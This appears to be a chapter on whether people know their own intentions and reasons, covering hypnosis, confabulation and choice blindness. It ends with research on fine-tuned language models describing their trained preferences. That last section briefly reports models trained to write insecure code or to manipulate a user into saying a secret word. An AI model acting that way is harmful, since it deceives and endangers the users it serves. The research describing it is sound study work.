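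Someone who is well aware of her intention to press should know precisely when she pressed. On this model, the perceived time of her press should shift less than other people's, and that of the tone should shift more. The patients with corticobasal syndrome may be the opposite case, as Wolpe and colleagues suggested. In the simplest version of the model, a change in precision makes one shift smaller and the other larger by the same amount, so their sum stays the same. A researcher who reported only the total could then miss a difference in how well people know their own intentions.

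## Hypnotic suggestion and actions that feel involuntary

A hypnotist asks Ruth to hold out her arm and imagine that an invisible balloon is pulling it up. The arm rises. When he asks what happened, she says she didn't lift it and it went up by itself. Nobody else moved her arm, whereas in I Spy an accomplice moved the cursor, and Ruth has no brain damage. Unlike VR, whose hand grabbed food she wasn't reaching for, Ruth did what the hypnotist asked. If she lifted the arm on purpose and means what she says, this is a clearer case of an intended action that feels unintended than anarchic hand is.

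According to Lush and colleagues, over 70% of people typically respond to a suggestion of this type. Hallucinations are harder to produce, and Dienes (2012), in *Is hypnotic responding the strategic relinquishment of metacognition?*, estimates that only about 10% of people can reliably make a pale object look red. Researchers measure responsiveness with a standard set of suggestions and call roughly the top tenth of scorers "highly hypnotisable". Scores stay fairly stable, even over 25 years.

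The induction, the talk of relaxation and sleepiness that usually comes first, matters less than most people think. Dienes reports that people who pass two out of seven suggestions without an induction pass about two and a half with one. A sugar pill labelled "hypnotic" or a blow on a gong can also serve as an induction. So a special trance probably explains little of what Ruth's arm did.

### Signs of a purpose

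Responses to hypnotic suggestion are more selective than a reflex such as the knee jerk, which happens whatever the patient is trying to do. Spanos and colleagues gave people a post-hypnotic suggestion, one that takes effect after hypnosis ends, to touch an eyebrow when they heard the word "experiment". People didn't do it when the word came up in a different setting. Dienes also cites evidence that hypnosis has no special power to make people act against their principles.

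Lynn and colleagues argued in 1990 that no stimulus inevitably triggers a suggested response, and that responding seems to use mental resources such as attention. In *Hypnotic involuntariness and the classic suggestion effect*, Polito and Arbige (2024) describe this argument but also mention a study by King and Council in which some people responded with little intentional control. People may therefore differ in how they produce suggested responses.

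Ruth's arm may simply follow a vivid picture in her mind. Zamansky and Clark tested this idea by suggesting to people that their arm was too rigid to bend, then asking them to imagine it bending. Highly hypnotisable people described their imagined arm bending while their real arm stayed straight.

People who feel a similar loss of control may differ in whether they tried to move. Gélébart, Fouré and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding hypnotic consciousness*, told 23 people that their left arm was as stiff as a metal bar, then invited them to try to bend it. Three bent it. Among the rest, some people's arms trembled and others' stayed still, but both groups gave similar ratings of lost control. In interviews, those whose arms trembled said they had tried to bend them. The others said they hadn't tried, because bending the arm felt impossible or the command to move felt blocked. The ratings alone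 wouldn't have revealed this difference.

### Three explanations of the rising arm

Zoltán Dienes and Josef Perner proposed *cold control theory*, which applies higher-order thought theory to hypnosis. In Ruth's case, it would work like this:

1. Ruth wants to respond to the suggestion, so she forms an intention to raise her arm.
2. The intention raises the arm in the usual way.
3. She has an inaccurate higher-order thought, to the effect that she isn't intending to raise it.
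4. She feels the arm go up, is aware of no intention behind it, and so experiences it as rising by itself.

The control is "cold" because it lacks an accurate higher-order thought, or HOT. Lush and colleagues argue that Ruth can manage this without noticing because she has two intentions. She can be fully aware of her general intention to have a hypnotic experience, as long as she is unaware of her specific intention to lift her arm. The theory explains hallucinations in the same way. Someone who imagines a red object without being aware of intending to will seem to see it.

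Woody and Bowers's *dissociated control theory* differs at the first step. It holds that the brain's executive system, which depends on the frontal lobes, normally supervises a lower-level system that can run habitual actions by itself. Hypnosis weakens the executive system, so the hypnotist's words trigger the lower-level system directly. On this account, Ruth never forms an intention to raise her arm, and she is right to say so. This process resembles the triggered routine that best explains most anarchic hand movements.

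Social-cognitive theories explain Ruth's behaviour as they would other social behaviour, by saying that she knows how hypnotised people are supposed to act and wants to do it well. Sarbin and Coe compared hypnotised people to actors so absorbed in a part that they forget they are acting. Kirsch thought the main cause was expectation, and that Ruth's arm movement would feel automatic because she expected it to, much as a placebo relieves pain. Kirsch and Lynn later proposed that all actions are automatic, so Ruth's feeling is accurate, unlike the usual feeling of control. Sheldrake and Dienes, in *Can Imagining Actions as Occurring Involuntarily Cause Intentional Behaviour to Feel Involuntary?*, object that this ignores a real difference between following a habit and doing a task that needs executive control.

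Cold control is compatible with much of the social-cognitive view, since social pressure could lead Ruth to lose track of her intention. But Dienes points out that if expectation produces the experience directly, she need not be wrong about her intentions. Her denial is therefore a mistake on only some of these theories.

### Can suggestion achieve more than effort?

Cold control theory makes a falsifiable prediction. If a suggested action differs from an ordinary one only in what the person thinks about her intention, then the same intention should produce the same result in both cases. Ruth should be able to do on purpose anything she can do under suggestion, provided that she is equally motivated and equally confident of success.

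The hardest case for the theory comes from the Stroop task, where hypnotic suggestion seems to give people an ability they otherwise lack. In this task, people name the colour of a printed word and ignore its meaning. They are slower when "RED" is printed in blue than when a neutral word such as "SHIP" is, and this delay is called interference. In 2002 Raz and colleagues told highly hypnotisable people that the words would look like meaningless symbols, and the interference shrank. But the comparison was unfair, because nobody had asked them to imagine the words as meaningless when they did the task without the suggestion.

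In *Can unconscious intentions be more effective than conscious intentions?*, Palfi, Parris and colleagues (2021) had highly hypnotisable students do the task in three conditions. In one, a clap activated a post-hypnotic suggestion that the words were meaningless. In another, the students deliberately imagined the words as meaningless, and in the third they made no such attempt. The team ran a pilot and then a larger, preregistered experiment.

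| | Normal interference | Reduction under suggestion | Reduction by deliberate imagining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot (30 people) | 60 ms | 34 ms | 9 ms |
| Registered experiment (48 people) | 100 ms | 28 ms | 32 ms |

The pilot results counted against cold control. Palfi and colleagues compared hypotheses using Bayes factors, which measure how much better one hypothesis predicts the data than another. The pilot data favoured an advantage for suggestion by four to one, but the data from the registered experiment favoured no difference by nearly four to one. Participants in the registered experiment expected the two methods to work equally well, yet they rated their control over the words' meaning at 2.06 out of 3 when imagining and 1.48 under suggestion. Those who did well with one method also tended to do well with the other (a correlation of 0.70), as they would if they used the same strategy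 for both.

The registered result deserves more weight, but it isn't decisive. It supports "no difference" only if suggestion was expected to have an advantage of roughly 23 milliseconds or more, so it can't exclude a small one. Participants also said they felt slightly hypnotised while deliberately imagining, which made the two conditions less distinct. Between the experiments, the team rewrote the instructions to make it clearer that people could use the same strategy voluntarily. This was reasonable, since people can't choose a strategy they don't know they have, but blaming the instructions would be too easy a way to defend the theory against every failed test.

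Other findings seem to show that suggestion works better than deliberate effort. In a brain-scanning study by Kosslyn and colleagues, a colour area in the left hemisphere became active when people hallucinated colour under hypnosis, but not when they were asked only to imagine it. Derbyshire and colleagues found that suggested pain felt stronger than imagined pain. Palfi and colleagues reply that neither team measured what the participants expected. People may also hold back when asked only to imagine, because they can tell that hypnosis is supposed to work better.

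The Clever Hands quiz, in which Wegner's students struggled to answer at random, may be a better challenge to cold control. *Hypnotic Clever Hands* (Polito, Barnier and Connors, 2018) gave the quiz to 60 highly hypnotisable people. According to Polito and Arbige, certain suggestions enabled participants to suppress correct answers. This would refute cold control only if the same people failed to suppress them voluntarily when trying equally hard and with equal confidence.

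Even if suggestion never outdid effort, that wouldn't prove suggested actions are intended. Many social-cognitive theorists would expect the same result. But the Stroop findings are a problem for dissociated control theory. Ignoring a misleading word normally takes executive control, so weakening that control should make the interference worse.

### Timing a press that feels involuntary

If Ruth only pretends that her arm moved by itself, the suggestion shouldn't affect intentional binding. In *The Power of Suggestion*, Lush, Caspar and colleagues (2017) hypnotised participants and suggested that their finger would later press a key by itself after a clap. They measured binding once participants were out of hypnosis. In other blocks, participants pressed the key voluntarily, or the experimenter pulled their finger down with a loop of fabric. The table shows how involuntary the press felt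 and how far the tone after it seemed to shift towards the press.

| Group | Measure | Voluntary press | Press under suggestion | Finger pulled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly hypnotisable (10 people) | Felt involuntariness (0–5) | 0.7 | 3.3 | 5.0 |
| Highly hypnotisable | Shift of the tone | 131 ms | 69 ms | 51 ms |
| Medium hypnotisable (14 people) | Felt involuntariness (0–5) | 0.3 | 0.4 | 4.9 |
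| Medium hypnotisable | Shift of the tone | 120 ms | 118 ms | 84 ms |

In the highly hypnotisable group, the suggestion roughly halved the shift. In the medium group, who didn't feel that their finger moved by itself, it made almost no difference. The judged time of the press gave no clear result.

Ten people is a small group, and the team had started with 18. They excluded seven who had described their presses as fully voluntary after at least one block, and one whose timing was too erratic. Excluding people who didn't have the experience makes sense in a study of that experience, but it makes the group averages less impressive. However, the pattern held when the team put those people back in. Across both groups, each extra point of felt involuntariness went with a drop of about 19 milliseconds in the shift.

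Lush and colleagues conclude that binding depends on being aware of one's intention. But the shift also fell when the experimenter pulled the participant's finger, and then the participant had no intention to press. Dissociated control theory would predict much the same numbers. The team argues that the suggested presses were intended because people chose their own moment to press and had to wait for the dot to go round the clock at least once. This is a good argument, but it doesn't depend on the binding result.

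### Why some people respond more than others

If cold control theory is right, highly hypnotisable people may be less aware of their own intentions even outside hypnosis. They don't seem to differ much from other people in more general abilities. Dienes and colleagues tested 180 people and found almost no relationship between hypnotisability and the ability to screen out irrelevant information, and a study of 116 people found no relationship between hypnotisability and several measures of attention.

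In *Time perception and the experience of agency in meditation and hypnosis*, Lush and Dienes (2019) describe an experiment that used Libet's clock. Highly hypnotisable people reported the latest urges to move, on average after the movement had happened, and people with low hypnotisability reported the earliest.

The binding experiment behind the cue combination model supports the same conclusion. Lush and colleagues compared 35 highly hypnotisable people with 35 people of low hypnotisability, without hypnotising anyone. The highly hypnotisable group's judgements of when they had pressed a key varied more from trial to trial (a standard deviation of 78 milliseconds, against 60). As the model predicts, the judged time of their presses also shifted further towards the tone (39 milliseconds, against 22). The data were inconclusive on whether the judged time of the tone shifted less towards the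 press.

However, the same group was also less consistent in reporting when they heard a tone they hadn't caused, so the result isn't specific to intentions. They may monitor their own minds less well in general, as the team suggests, or they may just have been less careful with the clock.

Terhune and Hedman (2017), in *Metacognition of agency is reduced in high hypnotic suggestibility*, tested awareness of control more directly. When participants' control was disrupted during a task, highly suggestible people's ratings of their own agency changed less than those of others. Someone who really has lost some control ought to notice, so Lush and Dienes's description of highly suggestible people as "less vulnerable" to such distortions misleadingly makes the result sound like an advantage.

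Dienes describes two experiments that tried to make people more hypnotisable. One used magnetic stimulation over part of the prefrontal cortex, which Dienes chose because it may support accurate higher-order thoughts. The stimulation raised 24 people's ratings of suggested experiences by about a third of a point on a scale from 0 to 5. In the other experiment, alcohol equivalent to about five glasses of wine in half an hour raised ratings by a full point compared with a placebo drink. Dienes admits that both methods affect much else in the frontal lobes, so a theory based on weakened executive control can explain the results equally well.

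### Producing the feeling on purpose

People normally can't tickle themselves because, according to the comparator model, the brain predicts the touch and dampens the sensation. In *Can Hypnosis Make You Ticklish?*, Polito, Roberts and colleagues (2024) tested in three experiments whether hypnosis could undo this. Suggestions that imitated a failure to monitor one's own actions made self-tickling feel more ticklish, especially for highly hypnotisable people and after an induction. So a suggestion may change how an action feels on the skin as well as who seems to be doing it. The stronger effect after an induction slightly supports the view that hypnosis adds something to suggestion.

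Sheldrake and Dienes ask whether people can learn to make their actions feel involuntary. Participants perform a suggested movement while imagining that it happens by itself and that they are unaware of any thought to the contrary. A pilot using six suggestions was inconclusive overall. The training seemed to help when the researchers analysed only movements, excluding hallucinations, but they chose that analysis after seeing the data.

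*Can the sense of agency and reality be altered by our meta-cognitive models?* (Zahedi, 2024) records that their plan to repeat the test with movements alone was accepted in May 2024, before they had collected any new data. One reviewer, Zoltan Kekecs, had pointed out that the trained group in the pilot practised each suggestion five times and the control group only once. The experimenter had also told the trained group that the aim was to make the movement feel involuntary, and people who are told this may well report that it did.

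### Do people just say what the hypnotist wants to hear?

The same worry applies to Ruth. She may have lifted her arm, known that she was lifting it, and said what she thought the hypnotist wanted to hear.

Spanos and colleagues looked for this kind of pretence by watching people who thought they were alone. Those told to fake their responses stopped responding, while naturally responsive people and those who had become responsive through training continued. Dienes adds that highly hypnotisable people pass lie detector tests that fakers fail, although lie detectors are not especially reliable. *Hypnotic suggestion versus sensory modulation of bodily awareness* found no correlation between people's responses to suggestion and their wish to make a good impression.

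Some reports are probably exaggerated. When Bates told trained participants to be honest, their gains were smaller. Sheldrake and Dienes reply that the instruction may have hinted that an honest person would report less. That is possible, but some participants were probably trying to please.

Measures that don't rely on people's reports of control are harder to fake. To fake the binding result, participants would have had to know that a tone should seem to come later after an involuntary press than after a voluntary one, and then move the dot by the right few hundredths of a second, trial after trial, which few volunteers could do. But in an experiment by Desantis and colleagues, the shift of the tone also shrank when people wrongly thought that someone else had caused it. So reduced binding is good evidence that the suggestion changed what people believed or experienced, but weak evidence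 about whether they intended to press.

More surprisingly, Polito and colleagues think participants' wish to meet expectations may explain how they behaved when they tickled themselves, but not how ticklish they said it felt. Behavioural measures may therefore be open to this pressure too.

The evidence makes it likely that a person can act on an intention while sincerely denying that she has it. Binding and the people who kept responding when they thought they were alone are the main evidence that such denials are sincere. We have reason to think an intention is present because suggested actions fit the request and the setting so well. Dissociated control theorists can still say that a well-practised routine might fit them too, and simple arm-raising can't rule this out. But it is harder to believe that a routine explains the behaviour of someone who waits for the dot to go round and then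 chooses when to press.

Dienes and Perner think that spirit possession often works in the same way as hypnosis. In *Phenomenological Control as Cold Control*, Dienes, Lush and colleagues (2022) treat hypnotisability as one example of a general ability to create experiences that suit a person's goals. If they are right, some volunteers in experiments like I Spy may really have felt what they thought the experimenter expected them to feel.

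## How accurately people report the reasons for their choices

Unlike hypnotised people, whose reports are partly shaped by a hypnotist telling them how their action should feel, shoppers explain without hesitation or prompting why they like a pair of stockings. The best-known evidence that such reasons can be wrong comes from Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977).

### What the shoppers left out

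In a supposed consumer survey, Nisbett and Wilson asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People picked the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, but nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice. When the interviewer asked whether position could have mattered, nearly everyone said no. Nisbett and Wilson suggest that people were used to shopping around, so they held off from choosing the pairs they saw first.

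The shoppers may have denied the effect to avoid looking silly, as Nisbett and Wilson admit. The effect was also on the group, so it is hard to say which individuals were wrong. A clearer example is another of their experiments, in which 81 students memorised word pairs such as "ocean" and "moon". The experimenters later asked them to name a detergent, expecting this pair to prompt the answer "Tide". Across eight such tests, the pairs doubled the frequency of the expected answer from 10% to 20%. Students almost never mentioned the pairs as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mother used it.

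But if 10% would have given the expected answer anyway, the pairs made no difference to about half of those who gave it. For them, "My mother uses it" may have been the correct explanation. When the experimenters asked directly about the pairs, about a third of the students agreed that the pairs had probably affected their answers. For some words nobody reported an effect, and for others far more people reported one than the pairs could have influenced.

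People also blamed things that had no effect. Some students watched a film while a power saw ran in the corridor, and 55% of them said the noise had lowered their ratings of the film, although it hadn't.

Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that they picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong. They add that their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports. Their studies therefore can't be used to estimate how often people are wrong in ordinary life. Their claim is about knowledge of what influenced a judgement, not knowledge of intentions, and they allow that someone may know whether she was pursuing a particular intention when an observer doesn't. Writers who cite the stockings study as proof that people don't know what they intend are going further than the paper does.

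### Observers who guessed just as well

Nisbett and Wilson think people explain their choices by asking what would plausibly cause such a choice. Someone who says she enjoyed a party because of the guests may only have asked herself why people enjoy parties and checked that her worst enemies weren't there. If so, an outsider from the same culture should be able to explain her choices about as well as she can.

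Nisbett and Bellows tested this by asking women to read a long job application from someone who wanted to be a crisis counsellor. The researchers varied five details, including whether the applicant was attractive, had excellent grades or had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. Participants judged the applicant in four ways and said how each detail had affected each judgement. Observers, who didn't read the application, answered general questions such as how much a person's attractiveness would affect their liking for her.

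| Judgement | Correlation between participants' and observers' answers | Correlation between participants' answers and the real effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy for clients | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

Participants accurately reported what influenced their judgements of intelligence, where everyone knows what is supposed to count, but observers were just as accurate (0.98). On the other judgements, both groups were wrong in much the same way. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that a correct report shows awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's, which is essentially the standard of privileged access.

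The psychologists Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller replied in 1978 that the statistical tests were inappropriate, and that Nisbett and Wilson had never defined the processes people supposedly can't report. When they reanalysed the job application data, they found clear evidence that participants had some access to their own mental processes.

The original analysis could have missed this because it compared averages. Suppose the spilled coffee made one reader like the applicant more and another like her less by the same amount, and both said so. Both would be right, but the average effect and the average report would be zero. Each correlation in the table is also based on only five points, one for each detail. By the usual formula, a correlation of 0.11 from five points is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.85 to 0.90. The figures can't support Nisbett and Wilson's statement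 that accuracy on these judgements was "literally nil".

*Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) adds that the comparison with observers is confounded, because two people can reach the same answer in different ways. Ruth may know that she vacuums early for lack of time, while her friend may guess it. The objection is good where both groups were right, but less convincing where they made the same mistakes, because introspection wouldn't explain why participants shared the errors of people who never saw the application. Something like a common theory of what makes people likeable probably shaped the participants' reports.

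### What people were paying attention to

Ericsson and Simon (1980) gave a different reply in *Verbal Reports as Data*, where they tried to work out when such reports are reliable. In their model, whatever a person attends to enters short-term memory. She can put it into words at the time, or shortly afterwards if she still remembers it. If an experimenter asks about something she never attended to, she has to infer the answer.

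The value of a report therefore depends partly on how the experimenter asks for it. Suppose someone has just solved a puzzle, and the experimenter asks whether she broke it into smaller goals. A plain "yes" is weak evidence, because she could say that without remembering anything. If she immediately describes a particular goal that fits both the puzzle and her moves, that is stronger evidence that she remembers it. Ericsson and Simon complain that experimenters tend to wait until the end of a long series of trials and then ask something like "How did you do these tasks?" This invites people to construct a general account.

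On Ericsson and Simon's model, a shopper could report that she had looked at the weave of the stockings, but she would have to guess at the effect of position because she had never considered it. They don't dispute that observers did as well as participants in Nisbett and Wilson's studies, and they say that people's motives and reasons may often not be available to them "directly or even at all". So their paper offers a rule for deciding which reports to trust more than a rebuttal. Applying the rule requires an independent way to find out what a person attended to. Otherwise, anyone defending introspection could blame every wrong report on inattention.

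### Reasons for a choice nobody made

The argument about observers had reached a standstill by the end of the 1980s. Johansson and Hall, at Lund University, wanted a method that could detect when an individual gave a false reason. For *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome in a simple decision task* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005), they showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed participants the chosen photograph and asked why they had chosen it. On three trials, he used a conjuring trick to hand them the photograph they had rejected.

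Participants pointed out only 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time, and no more than 26% even when the team included those reported in later interviews. People noticed more often when they had unlimited time to choose, but the similarity of the two faces made no difference. The team called this failure to notice "choice blindness".

Most participants explained a choice they hadn't made. Raters who didn't know which explanations were for real choices found both kinds equally emotional, detailed and certain. Some explanations of swapped choices mentioned a feature that only the substituted face had, so they can't have described the original reason. Others seemed to describe the original face. For example, one man holding a picture of a solemn woman said he had chosen her because she smiled. Many would have fitted either face.

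A year later, in *How something can be said about telling more than we can know*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) looked for subtler differences in a new set of explanations from 80 people. Some participants had answered briefly, while the experimenter had encouraged others to talk for up to a minute. The team compared 228 explanations of real choices with 163 of swapped ones by counting types of words and by using latent semantic analysis, a statistical method that compares texts based on which words tend to appear together. They found very few differences between the two sets.

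People explain choices they only believe they made much as they explain real ones, so a listener can't use fluency, detail or confidence to pick out the true explanations. The 2005 paper by Johansson and colleagues mentions a radical interpretation, on which people make up their reasons for real choices too. The similarity doesn't show this, because someone who believes that she chose the face in her hand will naturally describe it as she would describe one she had really chosen.

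Unlike the shoppers, who knew which stockings they had picked but may have been wrong about why, participants who missed a swap were wrong about which face they had picked, so they had no true reason to give for picking it. Choice blindness is therefore good evidence that people can produce reasons on request, but weaker evidence that they are wrong about their reasons for choices they did make.

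### Did they notice after all?

Many participants may have seen the swap and said nothing. Researchers at the University of Tübingen tested this in *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025). In one experiment, 41 people chose between colour photographs on a computer, and in another, 23 people chose between black-and-white faces. Each person made 30 choices, and after eight of them the computer showed the rejected picture as the chosen one. The picture stayed on the screen for five seconds before participants had to explain their choice, while a camera measured their pupils, which widen with surprise. At the end, the researchers revealed the swaps and asked participants to pick out the affected pairs from a sheet showing all 30.

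| | Photographs | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| Swaps reported at the time | 56% | 60% |
| Swaps picked out afterwards | 84% | 43% |
| Unreported swaps picked out afterwards | 83% | 29% |

Ten people in the first experiment never reported a swap while it was happening. Afterwards, nine of them said they had thought the swaps were part of the experiment, and eight said they had given reasons for the pictures they were shown. If that is true, their explanations weren't confabulations, because they took the question as a request to argue for something, as Swati did with her stockings.

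After hearing about the swaps, every participant in the first experiment claimed to have noticed them, but it is easy to agree in hindsight. The sheet isn't conclusive either, because a participant could remember which picture she preferred and which one she had to explain, and realise only then that they didn't match. Stronger evidence is that 30 of the 41 mentioned the swaps when asked whether they had noticed anything special, before the researchers revealed them. In the second experiment, 11 of 20 did.

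Pupils widened after swaps whether or not the participant reported them. The researchers call their results "conclusive evidence" that people noticed swaps and kept quiet. But a wider pupil shows only that the brain registered the mismatch, not that the person was conscious of it. Pärnamets and colleagues had already found that pupils widened after unreported swaps, and they attributed this to mental effort in people who hadn't noticed the swap.

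The trials that could best separate these explanations are those in which people neither reported the swap nor picked it out later. With photographs, there were only 16 usable trials like this, from 11 people, and the pupil widening was not statistically significant, but with faces it was. People may have noticed those face swaps and then forgotten them. It is equally possible that pupils react to a mismatch nobody is aware of, in which case pupil widening can't show that people noticed the other swaps.

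The participants' own statements are therefore better evidence than their pupil responses, at least for photographs. In the experiment with faces, which was closer to the original, about a quarter of the swaps went undetected. Someone at a computer can keep quiet about a swap because she supposes that she pressed the wrong key. The Lund experimenters handed over real cards, which removed that reason for silence, though a participant might still be reluctant to accuse the experimenter of a mistake.

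In *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues made such a mistake seem more likely. After the first of three swaps, a fake error message appeared on the screen, and an actor playing a researcher came to fix it. He seemed competent to some participants and incompetent to others. Of those who had met the incompetent researcher, 44% reported the second swap, compared with 11% of those who had met the competent one and 13% of a group who saw no error. By the third swap, the groups no longer differed significantly.

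The bungling may have made people look harder or made them readier to speak up, and the experiment doesn't show which. Either way, the number of people who complain is a poor measure of how many noticed. The original 13% is probably too low, though nobody knows by how much.

### How much did the kitchen matter?

In the studies described so far, experimenters tricked people or chose influences they expected people to miss. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) instead asked whether people know how much they care about ordinary things, such as the size of a home or the quality of its kitchen.

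Their participants made 100 choices between pairs of homes to rent, each described in a table of nine attributes. In the standard model of such choices, a person gives each attribute a weight (w), multiplies it by the home's score on that attribute (x) and adds up the results:

V = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₉x₉

Suppose Ruth gives size a weight of 0.75 and the kitchen 0.20, and ignores everything else. A home that scores 0.9 for size and 0.2 for its kitchen is worth 0.675 + 0.04 = 0.715 to her. A home that scores 0.5 for size and 0.9 for its kitchen is worth 0.375 + 0.18 = 0.555, so she chooses the first. One choice reveals little about her weights, but a computer can estimate all nine from 100 choices. Ruth then says how much she cared about each attribute, and the researchers calculate the correlation between her answers and the estimates.

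Only about 40% of participants used this full weighing method. The others took shortcuts, such as going by a single attribute or counting how many attributes favoured each home. Earlier studies had assumed that everyone used the full method, which may have made people seem less self-aware than they were. Morris and colleagues also fitted models of the shortcuts and asked participants which ones they had used.

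They also ran the experiment with films, and participants had to watch the trailer of one they had chosen. Finally, they showed each participant's choices to an observer, who tried to work out the weights and earned more money for better answers.

| Choices | Average correlation for the people who chose | Average correlation for observers | Choosers who identified their whole method |
|---|---|---|---|
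| Homes (same pairs for everyone) | 0.80 | About 0.63 | 35% |
| Homes (different pairs for each person) | 0.86 | Not tested | 36% |
| Films | 0.57 | About 0.32 | 47% |

Guessing would have identified the whole method about 17% of the time. People were therefore better than chance at describing how they had combined the attributes, but much better at saying which attributes mattered. The correlations for homes were high partly because around half the people went by a single attribute and only had to name it. Without these people, the average correlations were still 0.75 and 0.82 for homes, and 0.52 for films.

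These results surprised decision scientists. The team described the homes experiment to 147 of them and asked them to predict the average correlation. Their average guess was 0.44. Only three guessed 0.80, and nobody guessed higher.

The comparison with observers matters most because it is the test Nisbett and Wilson proposed. They knew of earlier studies in which clinicians and stockbrokers described with partial accuracy how they weighed information. They suspected that these experts were only reciting rules they had learned, and that their advantage would shrink or disappear when they were compared with a suitable group. In the new experiments, people kept their advantage over observers, even though the observers saw all 100 choices and had more to gain from being right.

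This doesn't quite prove introspection, because Ruth might know from years of renting that she can't stand a small flat, which an observer wouldn't know. Morris and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain the whole difference. People with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate about their weights, and observers did no better when they resembled the chooser in traits such as age and background. A stronger test would change how someone chooses in a way she couldn't predict, then check whether her report changes too. That would show whether the report is grounded, and researchers have since adapted the method to do this with language models.

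Accuracy also varied from almost perfect to worse than chance, and nothing the team measured explained much of the variation. People who rated themselves as insightful were not reliably more accurate, so a person's claim to know themselves well is probably not a reason to trust their explanations more.

### Why size is easier to report than position

Morris's participants could report accurately partly because they had attended to what they were reporting. They had to wait seven seconds before each choice, with the attributes listed in front of them, and were instructed to notice how they were choosing. These are close to the conditions in which Ericsson and Simon would expect good reports. Shoppers choosing stockings, by contrast, attend to the stockings rather than their position.

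Size is also a plausible reason for wanting a home, while position is an absurd reason for thinking one pair of stockings better made than another. Nisbett and Wilson predicted that people would be especially blind to influences like position, which they called the "mechanics of judgment". These include the order in which people see things and the contrast between one thing and the next. The wording of the question can't be the whole explanation, because shoppers still denied the effect of position when the interviewer suggested it.

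More fundamentally, people act on size as a consideration, but not on position, as with Roberto and his stockings. Someone who weighs size heavily wants a big home, and may think about that want while she chooses. A question about size therefore asks her what she wants, while one about position asks how her mind works, which she may be no better placed to know than a psychologist is.

The two sets of results don't conflict. Morris's model gave weights only to the nine listed attributes, and the order of the two homes was random. Someone could have unknowingly favoured the home on the right throughout and still have reported all nine weights accurately. We know less about how often people overlook such influences than the fame of the stockings study suggests. Morris, Perlmutter and colleagues, in *Are people aware of biases in their judgment and decision-making?*, observe that surprisingly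 few studies have tested this directly.

Ruth's spite is not much like either size or position. If she vacuums early to annoy the neighbour, she is acting on a consideration she probably thinks about, which suggests she should be able to report it. But she would rather not have this reason, whereas people don't usually mind admitting that they want a big kitchen. Morris and colleagues warn that people may be less accurate about social choices, because they may prefer not to know what moves them, or know and prefer not to say.

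## Language models trained to have a known preference

Researchers can secretly give a language model a new preference by fine-tuning it, which means training an existing model further on new examples, and then ask the model about that preference. No experimenter can do the same with how much Ruth cares about high ceilings. If researchers pick the new preference at random, the model can't guess it from common sense. They also know what the right answer should be, and can check from the model's choices that it learned the preference.

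### Describing a trained tendency

In 2025 Betley and colleagues trained models to pick the riskier of two options, without labelling any option as risky. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of one of these models, which answered "Risk-seeking" when asked to describe its predisposition in choosing between lotteries. Betley and colleagues also trained models to write insecure code, or to manoeuvre a user into saying a secret word, and these models too could often describe what they had learned to do.

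*Emergent Introspective Awareness* concludes that the models must have privileged access to their own workings, but there may be a simpler explanation. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* that this kind of fine-tuning often does little more than add one fixed pattern, a "steering vector", to the model's internal activity, which pushes the model towards a general concept such as risk. Adding the vector without any other training also made a model identify itself as risky or safe. The words most closely associated with the vector for safe behaviour included "cautious" and "lowering".

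*Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports similar results for insecure code and the word game. A single vector made a model describe its code as insecure in 87% of answers, compared with 85% after fine-tuning. The vectors for risk and for insecure code had almost nothing in common, so the results gave no sign of a general faculty of self-knowledge behind both.

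A model that leans towards the idea of risk might use the word "risk" whatever the question, much as Nisbett and Wilson's students said "Tide" more often after memorising "ocean" and "moon". Its answer is arguably still grounded, since removing the vector would remove both the risky choices and the description. But a one-word answer about a broad tendency requires very little self-knowledge.

### Random weights for Macbeth

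In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two OpenAI models from 2024, to choose on behalf of 100 characters. Macbeth always chose between condos, for instance, and Thor between refrigerators. The options differed on five attributes, and the team gave each character five random weights between −100 and 100, one for each attribute. The character preferred whichever option had the higher weighted total, as in the study of people choosing homes.

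Suppose Macbeth's weights are −80 for ceiling height, 30 for size and zero for everything else. A condo that scores 0.9 for ceiling height and 0.8 for size is worth −72 + 24 = −48 to him. One that scores 0.2 and 0.3 is worth −16 + 9 = −7, so he chooses the small condo with low ceilings, although someone guessing from common sense would expect him to choose the other one.

The training data contained 50 choices for each character but never the weights. The models then made 50 new choices for each character, from which the team estimated the weights they were using. The estimated weights correlated with the intended ones at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini. In separate conversations, the models considered a choice and reported only how heavily they were weighing each attribute. These conversations included none of the model's own choices, so it couldn't work out the weights from them.

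The team also trained the models on correct reports for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. Finally, it tested them on 100 new characters with no installed preferences, such as Jean Valjean choosing a cereal.

| Correlation between reported weights and the weights in use | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model guessing the installed weights | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After training on choices only | 0.54 | 0.50 |
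| After further training on correct reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Preferences nobody installed, before training on reports | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Preferences nobody installed, after training on reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The original models' guesses were almost useless, so common sense can't explain the trained models' accuracy. A correlation of 0.54 means that the reports account for only about 29% of the variation in the weights, and at 0.74 they account for about 55%. Plunkett and colleagues compare the 0.74 with the 0.80 that people reached when choosing homes, though those people had not been trained to report.

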